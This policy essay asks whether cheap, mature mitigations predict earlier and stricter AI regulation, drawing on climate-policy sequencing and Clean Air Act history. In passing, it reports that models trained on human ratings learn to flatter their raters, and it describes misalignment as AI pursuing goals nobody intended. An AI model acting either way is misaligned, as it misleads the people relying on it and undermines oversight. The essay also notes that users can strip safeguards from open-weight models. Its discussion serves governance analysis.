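# Mitigation cost as a predictor of which AI risks get regulated

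## How the cost of reducing a risk might predict regulation

According to the cost hypothesis, governments regulate a risk earlier and more strictly when a cheap, mature way of reducing it already exists. The hypothesis is based on a comparison with climate policy, where governments have often acted sooner on sectors with cheap clean substitutes, such as electricity generation, than on steel, shipping or livestock. If artificial intelligence (AI) follows the same pattern, rules on labelling AI-generated images are likely to come early because the tools exist, while rules on AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them are likely to come late or stay weak because nobody yet knows how to rule that behaviour out.

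A mitigation, here, is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. The mitigation cost is everything that people give up to reduce a risk by a stated amount, including money, model capabilities, and research that outsiders can no longer carry out.

### How climate analysts rank measures

Climate analysts use a narrower measure, the abatement cost, which is the cost of avoiding one tonne of greenhouse gas. Stéphane Hallegatte, a senior climate adviser at the World Bank, explains it with a heat pump in the bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023). A household that replaces its gas boiler pays for the pump and the electricity, and stops paying for gas. The abatement cost is the net cost of the switch divided by the tonnes avoided. With made-up numbers, a pump that costs $8,000 to install, saves $5,000 in running costs over its life and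 avoids 30 tonnes has an abatement cost of $100 a tonne. If it saves $9,000 instead, the abatement cost is about minus $33 a tonne, and the household saves money overall.

With enough of these figures, an analyst can draw a marginal abatement cost curve. The Clean Air Task Force, a climate organisation, sets out the steps in *Understanding a Marginal Abatement Cost Curve* (2026). For each measure, the analyst multiplies current emissions by the share the measure would remove to get its potential, then divides its lifetime net cost by that potential to get its cost per tonne. The analyst then draws each measure as a block, with its potential as the width and its cost per tonne as the height, and arranges the blocks from lowest to highest cost. The Environmental Defense Fund credits the consulting firm McKinsey with popularising the curve in 2007.

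Many ways of cutting emissions are cheap. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated in 2022 that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of that reduction would cost under $20 a tonne, with large contributions from solar and wind power, energy efficiency and methane cuts. A smaller part would save money.

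CATF also matches policies to positions on the curve. For measures that save money, regulation or removing a non-financial obstacle may be enough. More expensive measures need financial support as well as regulation, and the most expensive may need help from abroad. CATF's advice therefore already links cost to type of policy, though it concerns how to act more than when.

The IPCC cautions, in a note to its chart *Overview of mitigation options and their estimated ranges of costs and potentials*, that the order from low to high cost does not imply a sequence of implementation. Hallegatte goes further and thinks that starting with the cheapest options is often a mistake. It works for cutting emissions by 10%, but when the goal is to cut them to nearly zero, it can waste effort on dead ends such as a slightly better petrol engine, which is cheap per tonne of emissions avoided but still burns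 petrol. Some expensive work, such as retrofitting every building in a country, also has to start early because it takes decades. So even if the cost hypothesis correctly predicts what governments do, it doesn't follow that they are right to do it.

Costs also change, partly in response to policy. Hallegatte points out that the first curves, in 2007, put solar and wind among the expensive options. Heavy subsidies followed, and by 2023 the two were the cheapest ways to generate electricity. This complicates any test of the hypothesis, because a mitigation may be cheap today because a government intervened years ago. A fair test has to use the cost from before the rule was introduced.

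The sectors at the far end of the curve are those that climate analysts call hard to abate. Project Drawdown's *What are "hard-to-abate" emissions*, by the materials scientist Sarah Gleeson, gives several reasons for the difficulty. Cement kilns release carbon from the raw material itself, so a cleaner fuel removes only part of their emissions. Steelmaking needs temperatures above 1,000°C. Ships and aircraft need a denser energy source than commercial batteries, and heavy equipment is so costly and long-lived that owners replace it slowly. Heavy industry and long-distance transport directly emit about a fifth of the world's greenhouse gases.

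Climate Analytics' *Hard to abate* argues that steel and cement producers, and friendly governments, use the label "hard to abate" to justify delay when many of the most effective measures are available now. Even if that overstates the case, it is a useful warning, because the people with the best information about a mitigation's cost are often the people who would have to pay it, and this is also true of AI developers.

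### Carrying the ranking over to AI

AI researchers have a rough counterpart to abatement cost called the safety tax. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines it as the cost, not necessarily in money, of ensuring that a system is safe. This cost is usually mostly lost performance. The higher the tax, the stronger a developer's incentive to skip the safety measures. The paper's extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be perfectly safe from catastrophe, but hardly anyone would follow it.

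*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's behaviour through its training data, concludes that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it is simple to add and barely reduces capability. This is the cost hypothesis applied to companies instead of governments. Governments may not behave the same way, because a law also binds a company's competitors and can remove the commercial penalty for going first.

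Part of the tax is measurable. *SAVeR²* (2026), which concerns models that reason step by step before answering, compares a model's reasoning performance before and after safety training:

safety tax = performance before − performance after, or zero if performance did not fall.

If a model solved 80 of 100 test problems before safety training and 76 after it, the safety tax is four problems. Abatement cost in climate policy is a ratio, dollars per tonne. The safety tax is only the numerator of such a ratio, because no one has agreed on a unit of AI risk to divide by.

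For some risks, it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the cost of mitigation. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research must show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who is trying. An evaluator therefore learns less from a 99.9% score on a safety test than from the 0.1% of cases that failed. At best, AI mitigations can be sorted into broad cost bands, and much depends on whether a measure is mature, meaning that it is already widely used, has a known price, and has an agreed test of whether it works.

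Technical feasibility cannot stand in for cost as a predictor of regulation, because a feasible measure can still be expensive. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, in which at least 91% judged each measure technically feasible. For red lines that would halt a model's development or deployment, the figure was 97%, but the experts were not asked to estimate what halting would cost.

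Four AI risks spread across the range, roughly from cheap to costly.

The cheapest risk to address is probably unlabeled synthetic content. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) documents the use of AI-generated material in scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. A developer can mark such material with metadata stored in the file or with a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels, sound or word choice, although people can remove or forge both.

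A company may sell access to a powerful model, rent out computing power or make DNA to order without knowing who the customer is. Customer verification means checking the customer's identity, and sometimes the purpose of the purchase, before the sale.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Developers mostly train against it with human ratings of a model's answers, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a flawed proxy for good behaviour because models learn to flatter the people rating them. Dung and Mai note that this training is only moderately expensive and also makes models more usable. It resembles the measures on a climate cost curve that save money, and companies have adopted it widely. Getting good evidence that a very capable system will behave well in untested conditions is more expensive and remains to be done.

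The last risk is misuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Keeping the weights private would prevent this unless they were stolen, but it would also deny them to researchers and smaller firms that could not afford to train such a model themselves.

The order depends on how much reduction is required. Labelling is cheap if the aim is to mark the output of cooperative companies, but may be very expensive if the aim is to stop determined fraudsters. This problem, which also arose with the petrol engine, is why the definition of mitigation cost includes the words "by a stated amount".

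### Three claims and a ladder of rules

"Earlier and more strictly" packs several predictions together, and the evidence could support some of them without the others.

- Existence: a risk with a cheap, mature mitigation is more likely to have a rule at all.
- Timing: the rule arrives sooner. The clock has to start when people recognised the risk, otherwise an old problem with a slow response can look like a quick success.
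- Strictness: the rule is more binding.

Whether the rule then reduces the risk is a separate question. A law can arrive early, bind tightly and achieve very little.

The scale below ranks regulation by strictness, from no rule to an outright ban. The example is an imaginary chatbot that sometimes explains how to poison people.

| Rung | What the law requires | Example for the imaginary chatbot |
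|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing specific to the risk | The developer decides what to do |
| Disclosure | Giving users or the public certain information | A notice tells users about the problem |
| Procedural duty | Assessing, documenting, reporting or planning, with no required level of safety | The developer tests for poisoning advice and files the results, however bad |
| Performance standard | Achieving a measurable result | The chatbot refuses 999 of every 1,000 test requests |
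| Prohibition | Not doing the thing at all | Nobody may offer the chatbot |

The ladder leaves out rules that dictate a method. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* calls these prescriptive standards and doubts that regulators will ever know enough to tell firms exactly how to design and train their systems. Such a rule belongs near the performance standard, since a firm has either used the method or it hasn't. The rungs are also only a rough guide to effort, because a procedural duty enforced by inspectors may take a company more work than a performance standard that every product already meets.

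Difficulty in measuring results, as well as cost, could limit a rule to procedural duties. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) argues that performance standards suit general-purpose AI poorly because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them, and recommends making firms manage their own risks instead. The Regulatory Review's *A People-and-Processes Approach to AI Governance* also favours duties to plan and assess where performance standards are costly. If measurement matters in this way, misalignment would attract procedural duties even if the fix were cheap, as long as nobody could measure the result. The cost hypothesis partly accounts for this, because a mitigation counts as mature only if it has an agreed test. But evidence for the hypothesis may then reflect differences in measurability as much as differences in cost.

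### Mitigation cost and compliance cost

A firm's compliance cost is what it spends to satisfy a rule, whether or not the risk falls. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) draws a similar distinction in its guidelines for economic analysis, separating the private cost of compliance from social cost, which is everything society forgoes because of a regulation. For example, if a rule makes a product more expensive to produce, the price rises and people buy less of it. Social cost then includes both the firms' spending on compliance and the value of the lost sales.

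The regulated firm pays the compliance cost first, though EPA notes that the firm may pass it on to customers through higher prices. Mitigation cost falls on a wider group. If safety training makes a model worse at chemistry, honest chemists lose out along with the developer, and no one's accounts include the chemists' loss.

The cost of complying with a rule can differ greatly from the mitigation cost. A ban on publishing model weights would be cheap to comply with, since a company would only have to refrain from uploading a file, yet the mitigation cost could be very large. Conversely, companies can spend real money on paperwork without changing the risk.

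*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that process rules, such as a duty to register large models with the government, often have no substantial downside, while rules restricting how companies deploy models need careful cost-benefit analysis. If so, a legislature can pass a process rule on almost any risk, including one that nobody knows how to reduce. Mitigation cost would then be a much better predictor of how strict a rule is than of whether one exists.

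### Regulatory neglect

Regulatory neglect means regulation that is absent or weak relative to how severe people judge a risk to be. The following example is invented, and all its figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Harm avoided | Mitigation cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Risk B | 100 | 60 | 40 |

A government that has time for one law and wants to do the most good should start with B, which has a net gain of 40, compared with 9 for A. The cost hypothesis predicts that it will start with A. If it then stops, B is a neglected risk, and society misses the net gain of 40.

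Starting with A can be reasonable. Each unit of harm avoided costs 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so A would sit further left on a cost curve, and a government with only 1 to spend could afford nothing else. Doing both is best, with a net gain of 49. Starting with A becomes a problem when the easy law uses up the political attention needed to pass the hard one.

For a risk like misalignment, both of B's inputs would be guesses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed. The guesses matter a good deal, because if B's cost were 120 instead of 60, the net gain would become a loss of 20. The risk would be just as severe, and by the definition above it would still count as neglected if no law addressed it, but a government would be right to leave it alone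 at that cost.

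## The view that regulation follows cheap mitigations

The fullest argument for the cost hypothesis comes from research on why so few countries put a price on carbon. Many economists have long recommended one, either as a tax on each tonne emitted or as a cap on total emissions with tradable permits. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) report in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that by the end of 2020 only about 40 countries had a national carbon price and about 85% of global emissions had none. Most governments had started with other policies, often subsidies or standards for particular technologies.

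*Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) argues that policy sequencing, in which governments support clean technologies before restricting emissions, has political advantages. In California and the European Union, early support made clean technologies cheaper and created businesses with an interest in cutting emissions. Both changes made it easier to restrict emissions later. For the cost hypothesis, this means that a government can lower the price of a mitigation first and regulate afterwards.

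### How early support leads to stricter rules

*Step-by-Step*, an essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes the process. At the start, no strong industry gains from climate policy, while powerful ones stand to lose. So the government subsidises a few specific industries, since the same money spread across the whole economy would produce too little investment to change anyone's interests. Companies build factories and wind farms and then want policies that protect them. Prices also fall as production grows, so the next round of rules costs less. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this loop a "green spiral".

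Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues developed a more general model in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), published in a journal the following year as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*. In the model, the tightest of several barriers limits how strict a policy can be. An early policy that relaxes this barrier lets the next policy be stricter, until another barrier becomes the limit. They describe four kinds of barrier, with examples from Germany and California.

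Germany and California raised their renewable electricity targets as the cost of solar power fell. In 2000, solar power in Germany needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. A law passed that year guaranteed renewable producers a fixed long-term price, giving them a protected market to learn in. Costs fell steeply, though by 2017 global markets were driving most of the reductions. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, then set a target of at least 80% for 2050. In the United States, the median price of a large solar installation fell by almost 60% between 2007–9 and 2015, and California raised its target from 20% by 2020 to 33%, and later to 50% by 2030.

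Pahle's group doubts that cost is decisive at the beginning, when policies are small. It matters more as targets rise. The surcharge on German electricity bills that funded renewable support rose from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013. After heavy public criticism, the government moved towards auctions. This is another reason to expect cost to predict how strict a rule is better than whether it exists.

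Distribution means who pays and who gains. A few well-organised companies usually bear the cost of climate policy, while the benefits are spread across the world and across generations, so opponents can organise more easily than supporters. Germany designed its renewable energy law to benefit new manufacturers and investors outside the traditional utilities. It also reduced some opposition by exempting companies from the law's surcharge. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were at least partly exempt. In California, renewable energy companies and other green businesses helped defeat a 2010 ballot initiative that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules.

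Institutions can hinder policy when an agency lacks expertise or an opponent has a veto. Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, mainly to oversee nuclear safety. The ministry learned energy policy by running a small renewables scheme from 1991. In 2002 its minister won control of renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had mostly promoted established industry. California could rely on its Air Resources Board, which had regulated air pollution for decades before it turned to climate.

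The remaining barrier is free riding. A state or country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, and some of its industry may move elsewhere. California responded by barring its utilities from signing long-term contracts for coal power from other states. Germany pushed for common targets across the EU, and its purchases of solar panels helped lower the price for everyone else.

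The cost hypothesis addresses only one of these four barriers, and perhaps part of the distributional one, since there is less to fight over when the total cost is small. An agency's lack of expertise, or unregulated competitors abroad, could still hold up regulation of a risk that is cheap to reduce.

Germany and California are also two of the places where sequencing was most likely to have worked. Linsenmeier and colleagues studied a wider set of 15 countries that had adopted a carbon price. In 12 of them, carbon pricing tended to come after all seven other types of climate policy. They also counted how many of 48 possible combinations of policy type and economic sector each country had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more than countries that had not.

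The researchers don't treat this link as necessarily causal. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass other policies first to prepare for it, and richer or better-run countries may do more of everything. But later adopters had passed fewer other policies beforehand, after accounting for differences such as income and fossil fuel reserves. The researchers note that falling abatement costs could explain this, since later adopters could buy technology that others had already paid to make cheap.

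### Why cheapness might bring rules

Three mechanisms could connect low mitigation cost to regulation. The sequencing researchers describe two of them, and the third comes from the wording of environmental law.

Companies have less reason to oppose a rule when complying with it costs little. Suppose a rule would cost a company $50 million a year. Spending $5 million on lobbyists and lawsuits to stop it would be a good investment. If a new technology cuts the cost of compliance to $500,000 a year, the same campaign costs as much as ten years of compliance. Some companies will still object, perhaps because they fear further rules, but fewer will pay to fight it.

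*Home State Effect* reports that electric utilities based in US states with stronger climate policies were less likely to go to court to oppose the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule on power plant emissions. The mechanism predicts this, although the politics of those states could have influenced the utilities in other ways. The mechanism can also work if opponents only become neutral. *Building Winning Climate Coalitions* describes how campaigners designed policies to win the support, "or at least neutrality", of utilities and industrial unions.

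Businesses that can cut their emissions may still want public money for doing so. *The Decarbonization Bargain* reports that a growing number of carbon-intensive companies with a way to decarbonise have joined green groups in demanding more public spending on climate. Their demand for subsidies doesn't show that they would accept restrictions.

*Sequencing decarbonization policies to manage their macroeconomic impacts* (Fries, 2023) presents the economic model that comes closest to the cost hypothesis applied to sectors. In the model, governments can manage the cost of climate policy by subsidising low-carbon investment before they price carbon, and by starting in sectors where low-carbon inputs are good substitutes for the old ones. This explanation relies more on economy-wide effects than on lobbying, so it could hold even where companies have little political influence.

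A second mechanism is lobbying by companies that sell a mitigation and want a rule requiring others to buy it. An early subsidy or a voluntary market leads these companies to invest, and a mandate then makes their investment more valuable. *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, a 2015 article by Meckling and three colleagues, argues that green industrial policy "builds support for carbon regulation."

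The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that falling costs help. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) studied the EU's emissions trading system and renewable energy directive in *Starting low, reaching high?*, drawing on interviews with 19 experts. Cheaper renewables made carbon pricing less costly, but for years the renewables industry and the supporters of carbon pricing were rivals, and the industry saw emissions trading as a threat to its subsidies. It pushed for ambitious carbon prices only later. Sellers of a mitigation want rules that increase demand for their product, and they may resist a different rule that would reduce the harm at lower cost.

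The third mechanism is legal. Some statutes limit what a regulator may demand to what existing technology can do. Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act, *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, requires EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking into account its cost, its energy requirements, and its other effects on health and the environment. The emission limit is whatever a plant can achieve with that system. If the best demonstrated filter removes 90% of a pollutant at a reasonable cost, EPA can require a 90% cut but not a 99% cut, even if the remaining 10% does serious harm.

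The limit still lets a regulator go somewhat beyond current practice, though the regulator has to be able to defend the step. The US Congressional Research Service (2014) notes a court ruling that "adequately demonstrated" does not require any existing plant to meet the standard already.

A dispute over carbon capture shows how much can depend on whether a mitigation is judged to be proven and cheap. In 2024 EPA set standards that would require some power plants to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide. A group of US states, in a comment sent by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), objected that carbon capture was not adequately demonstrated and its cost was unreasonable. Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), replied that EPA's original judgment was right. By then EPA (2025) had proposed to repeal the standards, mainly on the ground that power plants do not contribute significantly to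 dangerous air pollution. Its alternative was a narrower repeal of the requirements based on carbon capture. Chemnick (2026) reported in *Power plant repeal* that by April 2026 industry insiders expected the final version to rely on doubts about carbon capture and about burning gas alongside coal.

Whether a mitigation is mature can itself be a political question and a matter of legal dispute. Phrases in other laws, such as "best available", "feasible" and "state of the art", invite similar arguments, and the EU's rule on labelling AI-generated content limits the duty to what is technically feasible. Clauses like these can also make rules stricter over time, because a regulator can raise its demands as the technology improves without waiting for a new law. But they also give a company a reason not to prove that a mitigation is possible, if it expects that it would then have to install it.

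This mechanism constrains agencies that apply a statute. A legislature can still write a law without such a clause, or ban the activity.

### What the view predicts for four AI risks

The sequencing research is about climate, so applying its argument to AI is an inference. The table shows how each mechanism applies to the four risks.

| Risk | Likely opposition | Who would gain from a mandate | What a legal standard could cite |
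|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled synthetic content | Weak, since marking is cheap | Sellers of watermarking and detection tools | Metadata and watermarks |
| Unverified customers | Moderate, since checks slow sales and intrude on privacy | Identity-checking firms, and sellers who already check | Identity checks used in other industries |
| Misalignment | Strong, if developers must prove a model safe | Testing and auditing firms | Tests that can find bad behaviour but can't rule it out |
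| Misuse of open-weight models | Strong, from developers and users of open models | Developers of closed models | Safeguards that users can remove |

If this view is right, labelling rules should come first and be fairly binding, at least for companies that cooperate. Their effect on risk will probably be limited, because a rule tied to feasible marking can't demand a mark that nobody can remove.

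Customer verification should follow, probably starting with services whose sellers already know most of their customers. Those sellers have reason to support a mandate because it would impose the same checks on competitors who skip them. Free riding could delay the mandate, since customers who dislike the checks can buy from sellers in a country without them.

For misalignment, the view predicts little more than procedural duties until someone develops a convincing test of safety. If AI followed the climate sequence, governments would first pay for alignment research and better tests, then require results once companies could deliver them at a tolerable cost. A law requiring proof of alignment today would be strong evidence against the view.

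Regulation of open-weight models is harder to predict. Restricting them is costly and no durable safeguard exists, and both facts suggest weak rules or none. But developers of closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones, even though they have no mitigation to sell, so lobbying would favor stricter rules. If strict rules on open weights did arrive early, they might reflect competition between companies more than the cost of reducing the risk.

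Two differences between AI and climate make these predictions less certain. First, solar panels got cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and old panels keep working when better ones appear. An alignment method that works on one model may fail on a more capable successor, so its cost could fall and then rise again. Second, AI develops much faster. Linsenmeier's group found that countries took between 5 and 18 years on average to get from other climate policies to a carbon price. At that pace, a sequence that started in 2025 would reach its strict stage between 2030 and 2043.

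### A route to stricter policy

Most of this literature is advice about how to get strict climate policy. *Laying Green Groundwork* (Driscoll 2025), for example, recommends supporting clean alternatives in the parts of the economy that drive growth, and taxing carbon once those alternatives exist. Governments can take this route, but they won't necessarily do so, and it may not be the only one.

Legal Planet's *The Inflation Reduction Act and the Sequencing of Climate Policy* (2022) makes the stronger claim that subsidies appear to be "a necessary precondition" for carbon pricing. Pahle and colleagues are more cautious and offer their conclusions as hypotheses. They say a convincing case has to show that a barrier existed, how an earlier policy helped overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result, which they admit is very hard to do. They also warn of "bad lock-ins", in which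 an early compromise blocks later progress. Rules that exempt older plants are a common example, because the exemptions are hard to remove. By some accounts, Germany's renewables companies became significant opponents of replacing their subsidies with stricter carbon pricing.

Making a mitigation cheap also doesn't remove the need for a rule. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026), Luo, Peng, Meckling and colleagues modelled US policies that begin with subsidies. To reach the same long-term emissions goal, the country still needed later restrictions of about the same size as if it had started with them. Peng's summary of the results in *What About Emissions?* puts the carbon price needed in 2050 at 11% higher if the restrictions come within ten years of the subsidies, up to 40% higher after twenty years, and 67% higher with both on-and-off subsidies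 and a long delay.

In the model, subsidies made clean energy grow, but without restrictions, much oil and gas use continued. Peng therefore describes the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 US law that subsidised clean energy, as an incomplete sequence. Congress had not followed the subsidies with a national carbon price, and later rollbacks weakened them.

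## Two rival views: rules that force mitigation, and politics that overrides cost

Researchers who study policy sequencing want governments to support a mitigation first and restrict the harm later. Technology forcing reverses that order. A government sets a requirement that current technology cannot meet cheaply, gives companies a deadline, and leaves them to develop technology that can. If this often works, the cost hypothesis confuses cause and effect, because regulation is what lowers the cost. Sorting risks by today's cost would then mostly show which ones governments had already acted on.

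A second rival view gives cost a smaller role. On this view, governments act when victims are visible, a shocking event has just happened, and the people who would pay for a rule are too scattered to stop it. They may therefore require an expensive fix soon after a disaster but go decades without requiring a cheap one because nobody demands it.

### Cars and the Clean Air Act

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts that the county's legal counsel stopped him, on the grounds that any such rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market. The federal statutes of 1965 and 1967 also authorised only limits that existing technology could meet, according to the D.C.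 Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling on the law that followed them.

Carmakers had little reason to improve that technology. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car, and he supported regulation for that reason. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the companies settled. According to a course timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare, regulation switched to technology forcing in 1970 because rules based on available technology had produced poor results.

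That year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90% cuts in three pollutants from new cars, although it was unclear how anyone would achieve them. The chief Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries would have to do what "seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy". The figures below come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

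| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Deadline after 1977 | Limit after 1977 (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981 | 1.0 |

Congress had also allowed EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith and effective technology was still unavailable. Five manufacturers applied in 1972. EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required a car to stay within the limits. EPA still refused the suspension, predicting that the companies could improve existing catalysts in time.

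The court agreed that EPA could rely on a reasonable forecast and did not have to wait for a finished product, but it doubted this forecast. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a summary by the law reporter ELR, reports that the judges found the carmakers had shown the technology was not available, and that they sent the case back to EPA rather than order a suspension. Interim limits took effect for 1975 cars, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full cuts and eased the limit on nitrogen oxides.

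Even the interim limits led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. The first ones passed exhaust over small amounts of platinum, palladium and rhodium, which helped to burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. They worked properly only with unleaded petrol, so fuel suppliers had to provide it. No new cars had a catalyst in the 1974 model year, but more than 80% did the next year, and by 1980 all did. A later "three-way" catalyst also removed nitrogen oxides.

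The EPA later estimated the cost of the 90% cuts at $746 a car. Tighter standards in 1994, which cut hydrocarbons by a further 35% and nitrogen oxides by 60%, added only about $97. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) describes today's cars as 99% cleaner than those of 1970 and attributes much of the improvement to the catalytic converter.

This is a serious counterexample to what the cost hypothesis predicts about timing, because Congress passed a strict performance standard before a cheap, mature mitigation existed. The mitigation came later. Cost still mattered after the law passed, since the carmakers won delays of five or six years and a nitrogen oxide limit two and a half times as high as the original. Those concessions would not show up in a comparison that used only the date of the law.

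The catalyst was also well past speculation in 1970. The National Research Council defines technology forcing as requiring a limit that companies can reach with technology proven in experiments or pilot projects but not yet in wide commercial use. So the case shows that a rule can turn a promising prototype into a cheap product, but not that it can produce a solution when researchers have no prototype.

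Patents offer some further evidence that rules force mitigation. Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 US patents on car emission controls from 1968 to 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s when the federal limits stopped tightening, and rose again in the 1990s. This pattern remains after adjusting for car patents in general. However, their direct measure of regulatory pressure, the estimated cost of compliance, did not significantly predict emission patents. They suspect that including the quiet 1980s in the average masked the effect. That may be right, but the year-by-year pattern could also reflect something else that changed in those decades.

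### When forcing fails

Another forcing rule from 1970, aimed at the same companies, did much worse. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, required cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. The agency set a measurable target, defined by the injuries to a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. The technology existed, and General Motors fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for testing. But NHTSA let carmakers instead install a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. General Motors sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. Chrysler made airbags standard in its domestic cars in 1988.

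Lee and colleagues discuss an explanation from the economists Gerard and Lave, who attribute the difference to credibility. NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, whereas EPA needed an act of Congress for a long delay. A company that expects the regulator to give way gains more by spending money on lawyers than on engineers. Lee and colleagues think the technologies themselves also deserve attention. They found that airbag patents rose with estimated compliance costs, so the rule may have advanced airbag technology even though it failed to get airbags into cars.

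On this account, a goal that looks unrealistic can have a purpose. In a law review article on the Clean Air Act, Giovinazzo argues that Congress deliberately chose such goals as a commitment that would make regulators and companies take the law seriously.

A believable threat does little to force mitigation unless industry has a plausible line of research to pursue. California's mandate for zero-emission cars demanded more than the technology could deliver, and the state revised it repeatedly. The mandate still encouraged carmakers to develop hybrids, so even an overambitious rule can lead to new technology. But a regulator has to judge what an industry could invent, and if it guesses wrong, the result may be an expensive device for the public or a target that nobody meets.

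Forcing mitigation also requires a measurable target. EPA could measure a car's emissions in grams per mile on a test stand. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes computing power as the equivalent for AI, because cloud companies already meter it. Developers would buy permits for large training runs, and would need fewer if independent evaluators judged their safeguards to be stronger. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". A cap on computing power alone would push developers to use less of it, whether or not their models became safer. The discount for better safeguards would reward safety more directly, but it would bring back the original problem of measuring safety.

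For misalignment, at least the measurable target is missing. In 1972 there was a test for cars, which one in 500 had passed, but there is no agreed test of whether a model is aligned. A government could first try to force the development of a test, for instance by requiring developers to show by a set date that their evaluations catch faults that outside experts have planted in a model. That requirement is narrower than proof of alignment, and it would be easy to see whether developers had met it.

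A forcing rule can also target the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard imposed only on the adapter can make the final product less safe than no standard would. One plausible reason is that the creator can leave safety work to the company that has to do it by law. Suitable standards on both companies improve safety and performance. These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet shown how large the backfiring effect is in practice.

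### Who pays and who benefits

Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, and that some ideas that get their attention still fail. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson explained part of this selection by how widely a policy spreads its costs and benefits. Gustavsson (1980) carefully describes his scheme in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. A cost is concentrated when it falls on one industry or place, and diffuse when the whole population shares it. Benefits can also be concentrated or diffuse, and the four combinations produce four kinds of politics.

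| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: two firms compete for a television licence | Entrepreneurial politics: Congress closes a tax loophole |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: Congress creates a tax loophole | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund social security |

In interest-group politics, both sides organise and keep renegotiating the terms. In client politics, the winners prefer little attention, because the losers might organise if they realised what they were losing. In majoritarian politics, few people have a strong reason to campaign either way. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest to explain, because opponents can organise more easily than supporters, as with climate policy.

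Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year. If five companies split the cost equally, each loses $20 million and has good reason to fight the rule. If 100 million customers split it, each loses a dollar and probably does nothing. The total mitigation cost is the same in both cases, so Wilson's grid predicts this difference and the cost hypothesis does not.

Congress does pass laws that impose concentrated costs, such as the car safety laws it adopted in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised companies. Wilson thought that new policies of this kind usually needed a dramatic event, unusual leadership, a new political elite or a slow change in public opinion. Supporters then tend to build a campaign around a villain and have little reason to compromise, because a moderate bill would attract less enthusiasm. The flat 90% target in the Clean Air Act looks like a product of such politics,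 which suggests that political demand can produce a rule that forces mitigation.

Most safety rules for advanced AI would also involve entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay for them and nearly everyone would gain a little protection. On Wilson's account, such rules will be rare until a shocking event or an effective campaigner comes along, and may then be stricter than the available technology justifies.

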